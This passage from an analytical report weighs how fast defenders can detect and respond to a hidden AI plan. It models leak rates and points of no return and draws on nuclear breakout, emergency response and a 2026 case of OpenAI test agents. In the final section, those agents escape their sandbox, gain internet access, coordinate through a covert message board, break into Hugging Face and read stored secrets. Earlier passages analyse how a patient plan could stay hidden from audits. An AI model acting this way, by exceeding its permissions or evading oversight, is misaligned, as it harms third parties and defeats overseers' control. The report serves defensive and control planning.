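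The effect is much larger for the two-year plan at the start of the report. Its one visible week is too short for a 10-day response, but a leak at least three days before that week would save the defenders. At 1% a week, the chance of such a leak is about 64%. The two-year plan is still harder to stop than the two-month one, but its planner would lose more often than it won. The claim that total length is irrelevant is true only if secrecy is close to perfect, and how close depends on the length of the plan:

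| Leak rate | Discovery within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a week | 41% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% a week | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.01% a week | 0.5% | 5% | 19% |

A planner that wants to hide for ten years with only a 5% risk of discovery needs a leak rate of about 0.01% a week, or about one leak every 190 years. That rate seems hard to achieve for a plan involving many people or machines, but less so for one that consists of a few files nobody has any reason to open.

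Those two cases differ in what causes the leak. Some risks build up with time. Each week an engineer might clear out an old server, or somebody who knows about the plan might talk. Other risks come only with actions, such as sending a message or making a purchase. If a plan needs 20 hidden actions and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the total risk is 18% whether the plan takes a month or a decade. Adding a leak rate of 0.5% a week raises the total to 37% for a one-year plan and 94% for a ten-year plan.

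In both EASI and the secret-project model of Hermans and colleagues, each action carries a risk of detection but waiting adds none, so they are poor models of a very patient planner.

Defenders can make waiting riskier for the planner by auditing regularly. An annual audit with a 20% chance of finding whatever is hidden has an 89% chance of finding it within ten years, even if the planner never does anything. This calculation assumes that the audits are independent. If the auditors look in the same places every year, the tenth audit will probably miss whatever the first nine missed.

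The 41% has the same problem, because it depends on the weeks being independent and the leak rate being known. Nobody has measured a leak rate for the plans of a hostile AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rate is 2% a week and a 50% chance that the plan never leaks. The average rate is still 1% a week, but the chance of discovery within a year is only 33%, and it stays below 50% however long the plan lasts.

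People also have to recognise a leak for what it is. If they understand only one in four of the leaks they find, the useful leak rate is 0.25% a week, and the chance of a useful discovery within the year drops to 12%.

### When is it too late?

In Sandia's analyses, sabotage is complete once the attacker damages the target, but theft is complete only once the thief gets out. Guards can therefore have more time to stop the same break-in if its purpose is theft.

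The deadline for stopping an AI takeover is much harder to identify. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to worry about is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This may come years before any AI is in charge. In one of his examples, a highly capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them to stop. Even if the resulting takeover lasted years, people would already be too late to prevent it.

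An earlier point of no return can greatly reduce the defenders' chances without changing anything they see. Suppose it comes on day 12 of the invented plan instead of day 20, while every step still happens on the same day and the defenders are just as quick. V is then 12 days, and the defenders' chance of success falls from 86% to 33%.

Kokotajlo's other examples fit the comparison less well because nobody in them needs to have a plan, so there may be no first visible step from which to measure V. In one, many weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. In another, persuasion technology has damaged public debate so badly that governments will not take the risk seriously. These examples are better understood as ways for R to become infinite.

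One commenter on the post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The time when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong a net you have, so you can't use that time to decide how strong a net to buy. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence.

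The objection matters for anyone calculating V, because each response has its own point of no return. Suppose the defenders of the invented plan have two options:

| Response | Time it takes | Last day it would work | Latest useful detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the planner's accounts | 1 day | day 6 | day 5 |
| Shut down the data centres | 10 days | day 20 | day 10 |

Suspending the accounts is ten times faster than the slow response, but it gives the defenders only a 63% chance of stopping the plan because it stops working so early. The slow response gives them an 86% chance. Having both doesn't raise the chance any further, but it lets defenders who notice the plan in the first five days stop it with little disruption. Anyone who combined the 1-day response from the first row with the 20-day deadline from the second would wrongly conclude that detection on day 18 was early enough.

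The commenter also doubted that there would be a single date, since people might lose influence a little at a time. Kokotajlo's post allows for this. In that case, how much a response would achieve would depend on the day it came, and a harm curve like the one in the secret-project model would describe this better than a deadline.

Some points of no return may turn out to be reversible. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (2025) led to a discussion of a "soft" version, at which people could still switch off the AI but no longer have the political will to do it. A commenter pointed out that political will comes and goes. If it came back while switching off the AI still worked, the defenders would again have a chance to stop the takeover.

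Defenders can sometimes undo a plan's result after the plan has succeeded. For example, a bank may be able to recall a transfer the morning after a thief has emptied an account. If defenders could undo the result of the invented plan for up to 15 days after it was complete, V would be 35 days, and their chance of success would be over 99%. Backups, spare equipment and legal powers to reverse a transaction all lengthen V in this way. How much they would help against an AI takeover depends on whether the AI had gained the power to prevent people from using them.

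### Nuclear breakout

Governments have used a version of this comparison in arms control for decades. They ask whether other countries would have "timely warning" that a state was making a bomb, meaning enough time to respond. In negotiations over Iran, the main measure was breakout time. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) gives the usual definition, which is the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

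*Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the US foreign policy institute FPRI, reports that the US government wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to at least a year. Breakout time is calculated from the centrifuges and uranium that Iran already had and excludes the years it took to acquire them, so it is much closer to V than to the length of the whole programme.

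The 2015 agreement tried to make V longer, as the museum's slower display case did. It limited how far Iran could enrich uranium and capped the number of operating centrifuges for ten years and the stockpile for fifteen, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. This gave inspectors and diplomats ten more months to detect and respond to a breakout, even if they worked no faster than before.

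Critics of the measure have argued about whether breakout time should end when a state has enough uranium for a bomb. Thielmann (2014) complained that this narrow definition leaves out the remaining steps to a weapon. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* adds that a state would be taking an enormous risk if it provoked military strikes for a single weapon. If the world could still intervene after Iran had the uranium, breakout time understates V. One argument for keeping the earlier endpoint is that the uranium might be much harder to find once the state had moved it out of a known plant.

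The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, publishes estimates for part of that remaining path. Its "conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon if it had already built and tested everything else. It excludes transport and final assembly. The table compares the current conversion times, from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), with the timeliness goals for inspections from an earlier edition, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

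| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a large diversion of material. In every row, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time in the range. Inspectors could therefore meet the goal exactly and still detect the diversion only as the state finished the parts, or weeks afterwards.

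Cochran found the one-month goal for metal puzzling for this reason, and he thought even detection within 7 to 10 days would be far too slow. In that time the IAEA's staff could not finish a report for its board, let alone wait for the board to report to the UN Security Council and for diplomatic pressure to work. R is longer than V, so the chance of stopping the plan by diplomacy is zero even if inspectors notice the theft the moment it happens. The defenders need either a much faster response or a rule that keeps such material out of the state's hands.

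The term "detection time" has different meanings in these documents. In the edition that Cochran quotes, it means the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which is a limit on D. The 2022 glossary defines it as the time *available* for detecting a step, for example from the diversion until the end of the path, which is much closer to V.

Both breakout time and the inspection goals work best when a state misuses material or plants that inspectors already know about. A state could also build a secret plant, which arms-control experts call "sneak-out". According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build nuclear weapons, it would more likely take this route. A longer breakout time at the known plants does not stop a state from building a secret one, and could make that route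 more attractive. Timely detection of a sneak-out depends on the leak rate and on how much of the plan is left when the leak happens.

Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, similarly argued that fixation on breakout distracts from the greater danger of sneak-out. It expected inspectors to notice an open breakout quickly, because any trace of uranium enriched beyond civilian levels would raise an alarm. Sceptics replied that governments might be slow to act on the alarm, because the evidence would probably be ambiguous, analysing it would take time, and Western governments dislike confrontation. Crisis Group answered that making a bomb's worth of material would take so much activity that nobody could mistake it for anything else. That is a good reason to expect a short D while inspectors are present, but it is a weaker guide to how long governments would then take to act.

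As of November 2026, Iran had not let the inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to them in 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the IAEA did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

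The IAEA has a record of the Isfahan plant because Iran declared it, but without access the agency can't tell whether it is a working plant or an empty hall. Nobody can calculate a reliable breakout time for it without knowing what is inside. Governments recognised the loss of access long ago, but 17 months after the bombing they were still trying to reverse it. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

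## How long defenders take to notice and to act

The defenders in the invented plan took 5 days to detect it and 10 days to respond. Both times are sums of smaller delays, many of which do not depend on how good the sensors are.

### The stages of a delay

The table divides the invented plan's 15 days of delay into stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The plan takes its first visible step | day 0 |
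| Recognition | A defender realises that something must be stopped | 5 days |
| Attribution | Investigators work out who or what is behind it | 4 days |
| Notification | They tell somebody who could act | 1 day |
| Authority | That person gets permission to act | 2 days |
| Decision | He or she chooses a countermeasure | 1 day |
| Action | Staff carry it out | 1 day |
| Effect | The countermeasure starts to work | 1 day |

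The detection time D ends at recognition, and the response time R covers the six stages after it. Defenders therefore have their own critical path, and its longest stage offers the most time to save. If engineers made the action stage ten times faster, R would fall from 10 days to 9.1. R would fall to 8 days if investigators finished attribution in half the time, or if a lawyer got permission to act while they were still working.

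Skipping attribution would cut R to 6 days and raise the chance of stopping the plan from 86% to 94%. Whether defenders can skip it depends on the countermeasure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security team. The exercise began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

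Until then they had struggled to choose a response, because the best options ruled each other out. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they needed China's help immediately. But they also found some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. (The game's designers chose the one-week delay, so it is not evidence of how long attribution takes.)

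Several parties may also be able to defend against a plan, including the AI's developer, the company that rents out the computers, the victim and a government, but they don't all notice it at the same time. For example, OpenAI did not notice its agent's break-in at Hugging Face until well after the threat had been contained, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Suppose three defenders would need 6, 12 and 25 days from the first visible step to an effective countermeasure, and the plan is visible for 20 days. If any one of them can stop the plan alone, the fastest does so on day 6. If all three have to act, perhaps because the AI is running in three countries, the plan succeeds because the slowest needs 25 days. In both cases, their average of about 14 days is the wrong number to compare with the 20 days.

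### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

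The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline, which makes it possible to time most of the stages:

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
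| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | at least 29 days |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office hears about it | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It sent the warning to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day. Checking it every hour would have saved at most a day and a half. The agency then took four days to confirm the weakness, including a two-day weekend.

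Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account, reports that the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

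The delay also occurs outside AI companies. Services Australia reported 165 of its own data breaches to the privacy regulator between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, and auditors found that 117 of the reports took 50 days or more to reach the regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

These dates are better evidence about detection and notification than about response. The break-in ended long before anyone knew of it, so there was nothing left to stop, and people would presumably have acted faster during an ongoing attack. But the 54 days may also make detection look better than it was. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed "billions" of past agent runs and found the breach, which it might never have found without that review.

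### From eight seconds to four years

Other emergencies show how much the delay depends on whether a person has to understand what is happening. On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Kemeny Commission (1979), which investigated the accident for President Carter, found that automatic controls shut down the reactor eight seconds later. But a valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, and the operators took 2 hours and 22 minutes to block the leak, about a thousand times as long as the automatic shutdown took. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

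Stock exchanges also use automatic stops. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. On 9 March 2020 that happened about four minutes after the market opened, according to a review by the exchanges' Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021).

For computer intrusions, the best-known measurement is "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of a network that don't produce the usual logs. The median is still far below the 416 days recorded in 2011, but part of that improvement is misleading because criminals who demand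 a ransom announce themselves, usually after the attack has succeeded. In Mandiant's cases from 2024, the median was 5 days when the attacker told the victim and 10 when the victim found the intruder unaided.

Public health officials time detection, notification and response separately. Thomas Frieden and colleagues (2021) proposed the "7-1-7" target of detecting an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notifying the authorities within 1 day, and completing the first response measures within another 7 days. Bochner and colleagues (2023) checked 41 health emergencies in five countries against it. Officials met the detection target in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. They met all three in only 27%, so even with moderate success at each stage, they were usually late in at least one.

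The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the British government ordered its first Covid lockdown on 23 March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) summed up the response as "too little, too late".

| Time | What was timed | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Pump failure to automatic reactor shutdown | 1979 | Kemeny Commission |
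| 4 minutes | Market opening to automatic trading halt | 2020 | Circuit Breaker Working Group |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Pump failure to operators blocking the leak | 1979 | Kemeny Commission |
| 14 days (median) | Intruder's entry to detection | 2025 | Mandiant |
| 15 days or less | Emergence to first response, in the 11 of 41 health emergencies that met every target | published 2023 | Bochner and colleagues |
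| 83 days | Medicare breach to OpenAI's warning | 2026 | Information Age |
| 83 days | First report of Covid to UK lockdown | 2019–20 | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
| 94 days | Governor's signature to California's AI safety law taking effect | 2025–26 | SB 53 |
| 4 years 3 months | Proposal of the EU AI Act to its first duties for general-purpose models | 2021–25 | EU AI Act |

The rows have different starting and finishing points, so adding or averaging them would not give a meaningful figure. As a rough test, Mandiant's figure can replace the invented detection time. If half of all intruders are still undetected after 14 days and the daily chance of detection is constant, the chance of remaining undetected for t days is 2^(−t/14). Defenders who need 10 days to respond must notice the 20-day plan by day 10, and they have a 1 − 2^(−10/14), or 39%, chance of doing so. With the invented average of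 5 days, the chance was 86%.

That test assumes an AI's plan would be about as hard to spot as an ordinary intrusion. It also works only if V starts when the intruder enters, as the 14 days do.

### Reporting deadlines and new laws

Two laws now require AI developers to tell officials about serious incidents. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice under the Act suggests deadlines for the first report: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

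These deadlines cover only the time between the developer becoming aware of an incident and an official receiving a report. They don't limit D or the time it takes to act on the report. Suppose a developer takes 54 days to notice a breach, as OpenAI may have done, and then reports it on the last day California allows. Officials would hear about it on day 69, and the developer would have met the deadline even if nobody had yet stopped the breach.

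The report might also go to the wrong people, or not be required. Under SB 53, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no power over an Australian website. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and the Medicare breach caused neither as far as anyone knows. A deadline can still shorten a delay. If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 15 days of documenting the breach, its email would have arrived at least two weeks earlier.

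Passing a new law takes longer than any deadline the law sets. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027, which would be at least six months after the agent broke in. California's law took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, but legislators had spent most of a year on it before that.

Legislation is therefore far too slow to be a response to a crisis, so it has to be part of the preparation for one. But governments often prepare only after something has gone wrong. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, points out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. It expects that rapid progress on global AI governance may also have to wait for a crisis. Learning this way works if people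 can recover from the first disaster, but after a takeover passed its point of no return, nobody would be in a position to write new rules.

### Why a warning may change nothing

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?* that governments and scientists had put great effort into detecting violations of arms treaties and too little into what to do next. A country considering a violation will worry more about the consequences of discovery than about discovery itself. The victim's evidence may not convince its allies, or its voters may not want to pay for rearmament.

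German rearmament fits his argument well. In March 1935, Hitler publicly announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited, so other countries didn't need inspections to detect the violations. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, which was also more than the treaty permitted.

A year after Iklé's article, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explained how a government can have the evidence and still not see what it means. The book distinguishes signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with them. The signals before Pearl Harbor look obvious now because historians know which ones to pick out. In 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but many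 clues pointed to attacks elsewhere. On the morning of the attack, a radar station in Hawaii picked up the approaching planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but an officer assumed they were American bombers due from California.

On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, Washington sent Hawaii a last warning by commercial telegraph. It reached the army's commander there hours after the attack. A warning emailed to a public inbox could be delayed in a somewhat similar way.

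Richard Betts, a political scientist, found in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that victims of surprise attacks had usually had some warning, and that their leaders' failure to act on it mattered more than any failure to collect it. Leaders may hesitate because mobilising an army is expensive and might provoke the enemy, or because no attack followed earlier warnings. In the spring of 1973, Israel mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When the signs returned in October, the government delayed full mobilisation until the morning Egypt attacked.

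This evidence is biased. If a country mobilises in time and the enemy gives up, the warning looks like a false alarm, so historians have many more clear cases of ignored warnings than of useful ones. The Cold War cases also involve hostile armies that everyone already feared. With AI, leaders would have less experience to go on, and companies would lose money by switching their systems off. Both would probably make hesitation worse.

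Betts concluded that better warning would help only to a limited extent, and that countries should build defences that could survive a late response. In this report's terms, he preferred lengthening V to relying on a short D + R.

### How to shorten the delays

Many of these delays result from choices. Without new technology, OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, and Services Australia could have checked its inbox more often.

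Governments and companies can shorten some stages by making decisions before a crisis begins. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, defenders would have to spend part of the crisis debating whether it was an emergency. If a company agreed in advance that a particular sign would allow the engineer on duty to suspend an AI system, the authority stage could shrink from days to minutes. Some governments have begun to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

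Rehearsals can reveal which stages of a response are slow. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. Engineers can rehearse with real systems. Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter from its handbook on running large computer systems, describes a test in which staff deliberately blocked access to one database. Important services failed within minutes, and the procedure for undoing the change didn't work, a fault the staff might otherwise have discovered in a real emergency. They restored everything within an hour by another method.

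The fastest option is to take people out of the response, as the reactor controls and the stock exchanges do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. These cut connections before people investigate. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Against an AI that is deliberately working against its defenders, he prefers a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which someone must authorise. This is slower, but the defenders can keep each measure in place until they are sure it has worked.

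### The price of false alarms

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company running the AI in the invented plan connects its monitor to an automatic stop. R falls from 10 days to 1, and the chance of stopping the plan rises from 86% to 98%. But the monitor also gives a false alarm once a month, and each unnecessary stop costs $20 million. The chance that a hostile plan begins in any one year is 1%.

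The company can expect 12 false alarms a year and 0.01 real ones, so only about one alarm in 1,200 is real. The false alarms cost $240 million a year. In return, the faster response raises the chance of stopping a plan by about 11 percentage points, which prevents 0.01 × 0.113 = 0.00113 successful plans a year. The stop is worth its cost if a successful plan would do more than

$240 million ÷ 0.00113 ≈ $210 billion

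of damage. A takeover would surely exceed that, but many smaller disasters would not.

A second check could make the stop much cheaper. Suppose an independent reviewer takes one more day, rejects 95% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 2% of the real ones. The company would then have 0.6 unnecessary stops a year, costing $12 million, and its chance of stopping the plan would still be 95%. The break-even damage would fall to about $14 billion. But if the reviewer rejected 10% of real alarms, the chance of stopping the plan would be 88%, barely better than with the original 10-day response.

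Suppose the automatic stop switches off a country's electricity grid, costing $50 billion each time. With the original monitor and no reviewer, the break-even damage is about $530 trillion, more than four times what the world produces in a year. Someone who expects a takeover to end civilisation could still judge the stop worthwhile in theory, but in practice the country would disconnect the monitor after the first or second blackout. Gruetzemacher also thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe measures because of the harm a false alarm would do, although he allows for exceptions when people have lost the ability to act themselves.

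False alarms do harm even when no response is automatic, because people learn to doubt later ones. If defenders wait another five days for proof after a year of false alarms, R rises from 10 days to 15 and their chance of stopping the plan falls from 86% to 63%.

### Emergency measures against a rogue AI

The quickest measures are small and targeted, such as isolating one system or cutting power to one data centre. A developer might be able to do either without outside help. These measures work only if the defenders know where the AI is running and it isn't running anywhere else. The players in RAND's exercise thought the US government was poorly equipped even for a targeted shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, had no plan ready, and would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign.

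If a hostile AI had already spread around the world, the options would be much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice:

| Option | How fast would it be? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space | Quick compared with other global options | Uncertain effect on the AI, enormous harm to people, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
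| Shutting down the global internet | Some partial methods might work within about a day, but physically disconnecting everything is infeasible in any useful time | Needs control of organisations in many countries, and a capable AI might find ways around it |
| Releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers | Potentially quick, but only if somebody has built them beforehand | Speculative, and people might lose control of the tools too |

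Vermeer concluded that none of these was likely to be a reliable solution. He considered only measures that one country could take quickly, which excluded anything that required long negotiations. If governments finished those negotiations before a crisis, they could quickly respond together with local and national measures that might do less damage and work better.

Preparation can also shorten the decision stage. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that hospitals, food supplies and backup power can cope with it. These preparations would also reduce the harm done by a shutdown if the alarm turned out to be false.

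The defenders would also have to keep the measures in place long enough. An AI that has lost its network connections might still exist on computers nobody has checked, and Gruetzemacher warns that restoring the connections before removing it would undo the defenders' progress. The effect stage may last only a day in the invented plan, but a real shutdown might have to continue for weeks while people searched for surviving copies and pressure to end it grew daily.

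## A real test: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were trying to pass a test rather than seize power. Both companies have since published dated accounts, which can be used to measure how long the defenders took to respond in a real case.

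The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well AI systems can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

### From the first sighting to the shutdown

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its research systems began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging these messages and also saw agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do.

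On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took it offline, blocked the weakness they knew about and withdrew the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July.

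Just after midnight on 8 July (all times UTC), less than two days after the rebuild, the agents were back on the internet. They had a new message board by that afternoon. Early on 11 July they first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. Within another 13 hours they had administrator access to several of its computer clusters. The intrusion ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off.

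OpenAI still didn't know about any of this. Its next alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and on 21 July the company announced its role.

### Eight days too late

OpenAI's detection time depends on which event counts as the first visible step:

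| Start counting from | Delay until the alert on 19 July | Time left before the first breach on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: agents leave their first message | 68 days | 60 days |
| 26 May: staff see messages and internet access | 54 days | 46 days |
| 27 June: staff investigate an alert | 22 days | 14 days |
| 5 July: staff rebuild the service | 14 days | 6 days |
| 8 July: agents regain internet access | 11 days | 3 days |

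OpenAI was eight days late in every row. Counting to 20 July, when staff learned what the agents had done to Hugging Face, adds a day to each delay and makes the delay from the June alert 23 days.

The choice of start date does change the diagnosis. If the count starts on 8 July, the problem was that OpenAI failed to see the activity. The company has software that reads the reasoning its models write out as they work and flags signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that it was not run on these evaluations. If the count starts on 27 June, staff had seen the activity and described it accurately, but they failed to understand its significance and decided that it could continue.

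The second diagnosis seems closer to the truth, because people at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the breach. The staff who investigated the June alert knew about the message board, but that knowledge did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post, published the same day, says that they "should have".

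The June decision was less strange than it looks now, because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software and staff would expect to see signs of hacking while it runs. They should still have been worried by where the agents were hacking.

Once staff decided to act, they moved fairly quickly, taking about five and a half hours to rebuild the service in July and about as long to begin stopping the test runs two weeks later. The first breach came at 04:38 on 11 July, so with that response time the critical detection point was about 23:00 on 10 July, well after all three sightings.

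That response time may be too short, since OpenAI had only begun to stop the agents by then. It finished blocking new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found one more version running. But even with a four-day response, the critical detection point would have been 7 July, after all three sightings.

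Slow detection was a much bigger problem than slow response. The agents regained internet access 3.2 days before the breach, and OpenAI took 11.5 days to notice. If 11.5 days were its average, OpenAI would have a 23% chance of preventing such a breach, according to the exponential formula from the timely-detection test. An instant response would raise that to only 24%. For a 90% chance, OpenAI would need to cut its average detection time to about 31 hours. One incident can't establish an average, but the result would be similar if the true average were a week.

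A few hours' delay could still do harm. Between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### One company could see the agents and the other could stop them

Hugging Face was much faster. Its security system uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from everyday noise, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with finding the intrusion. But according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system connected the signals without rating them as critical or alerting the staff on call, which delayed the company's response. The intrusion had also begun on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day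 of the week.

The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first breach, so detection and response took roughly that long. That was far too slow to keep the agents from reaching the rest of the network, which they did 13 hours after their first command, but fast enough to prevent most of the harm they might have done to customers. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

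Hugging Face may also have been lucky in its opponent. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks them down by day:

| Date | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 |

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their test runs. An attacker that kept up the pace of 11 July might have been harder to remove. The table also gives little hope of detecting a plan by the amount of activity. On 10 July, the last day OpenAI could have prevented the breach, the agents did less than a third as much as the day before.

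Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but could not shut them down, because they were running at OpenAI. It closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know it needed to, so they ran for another six days and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

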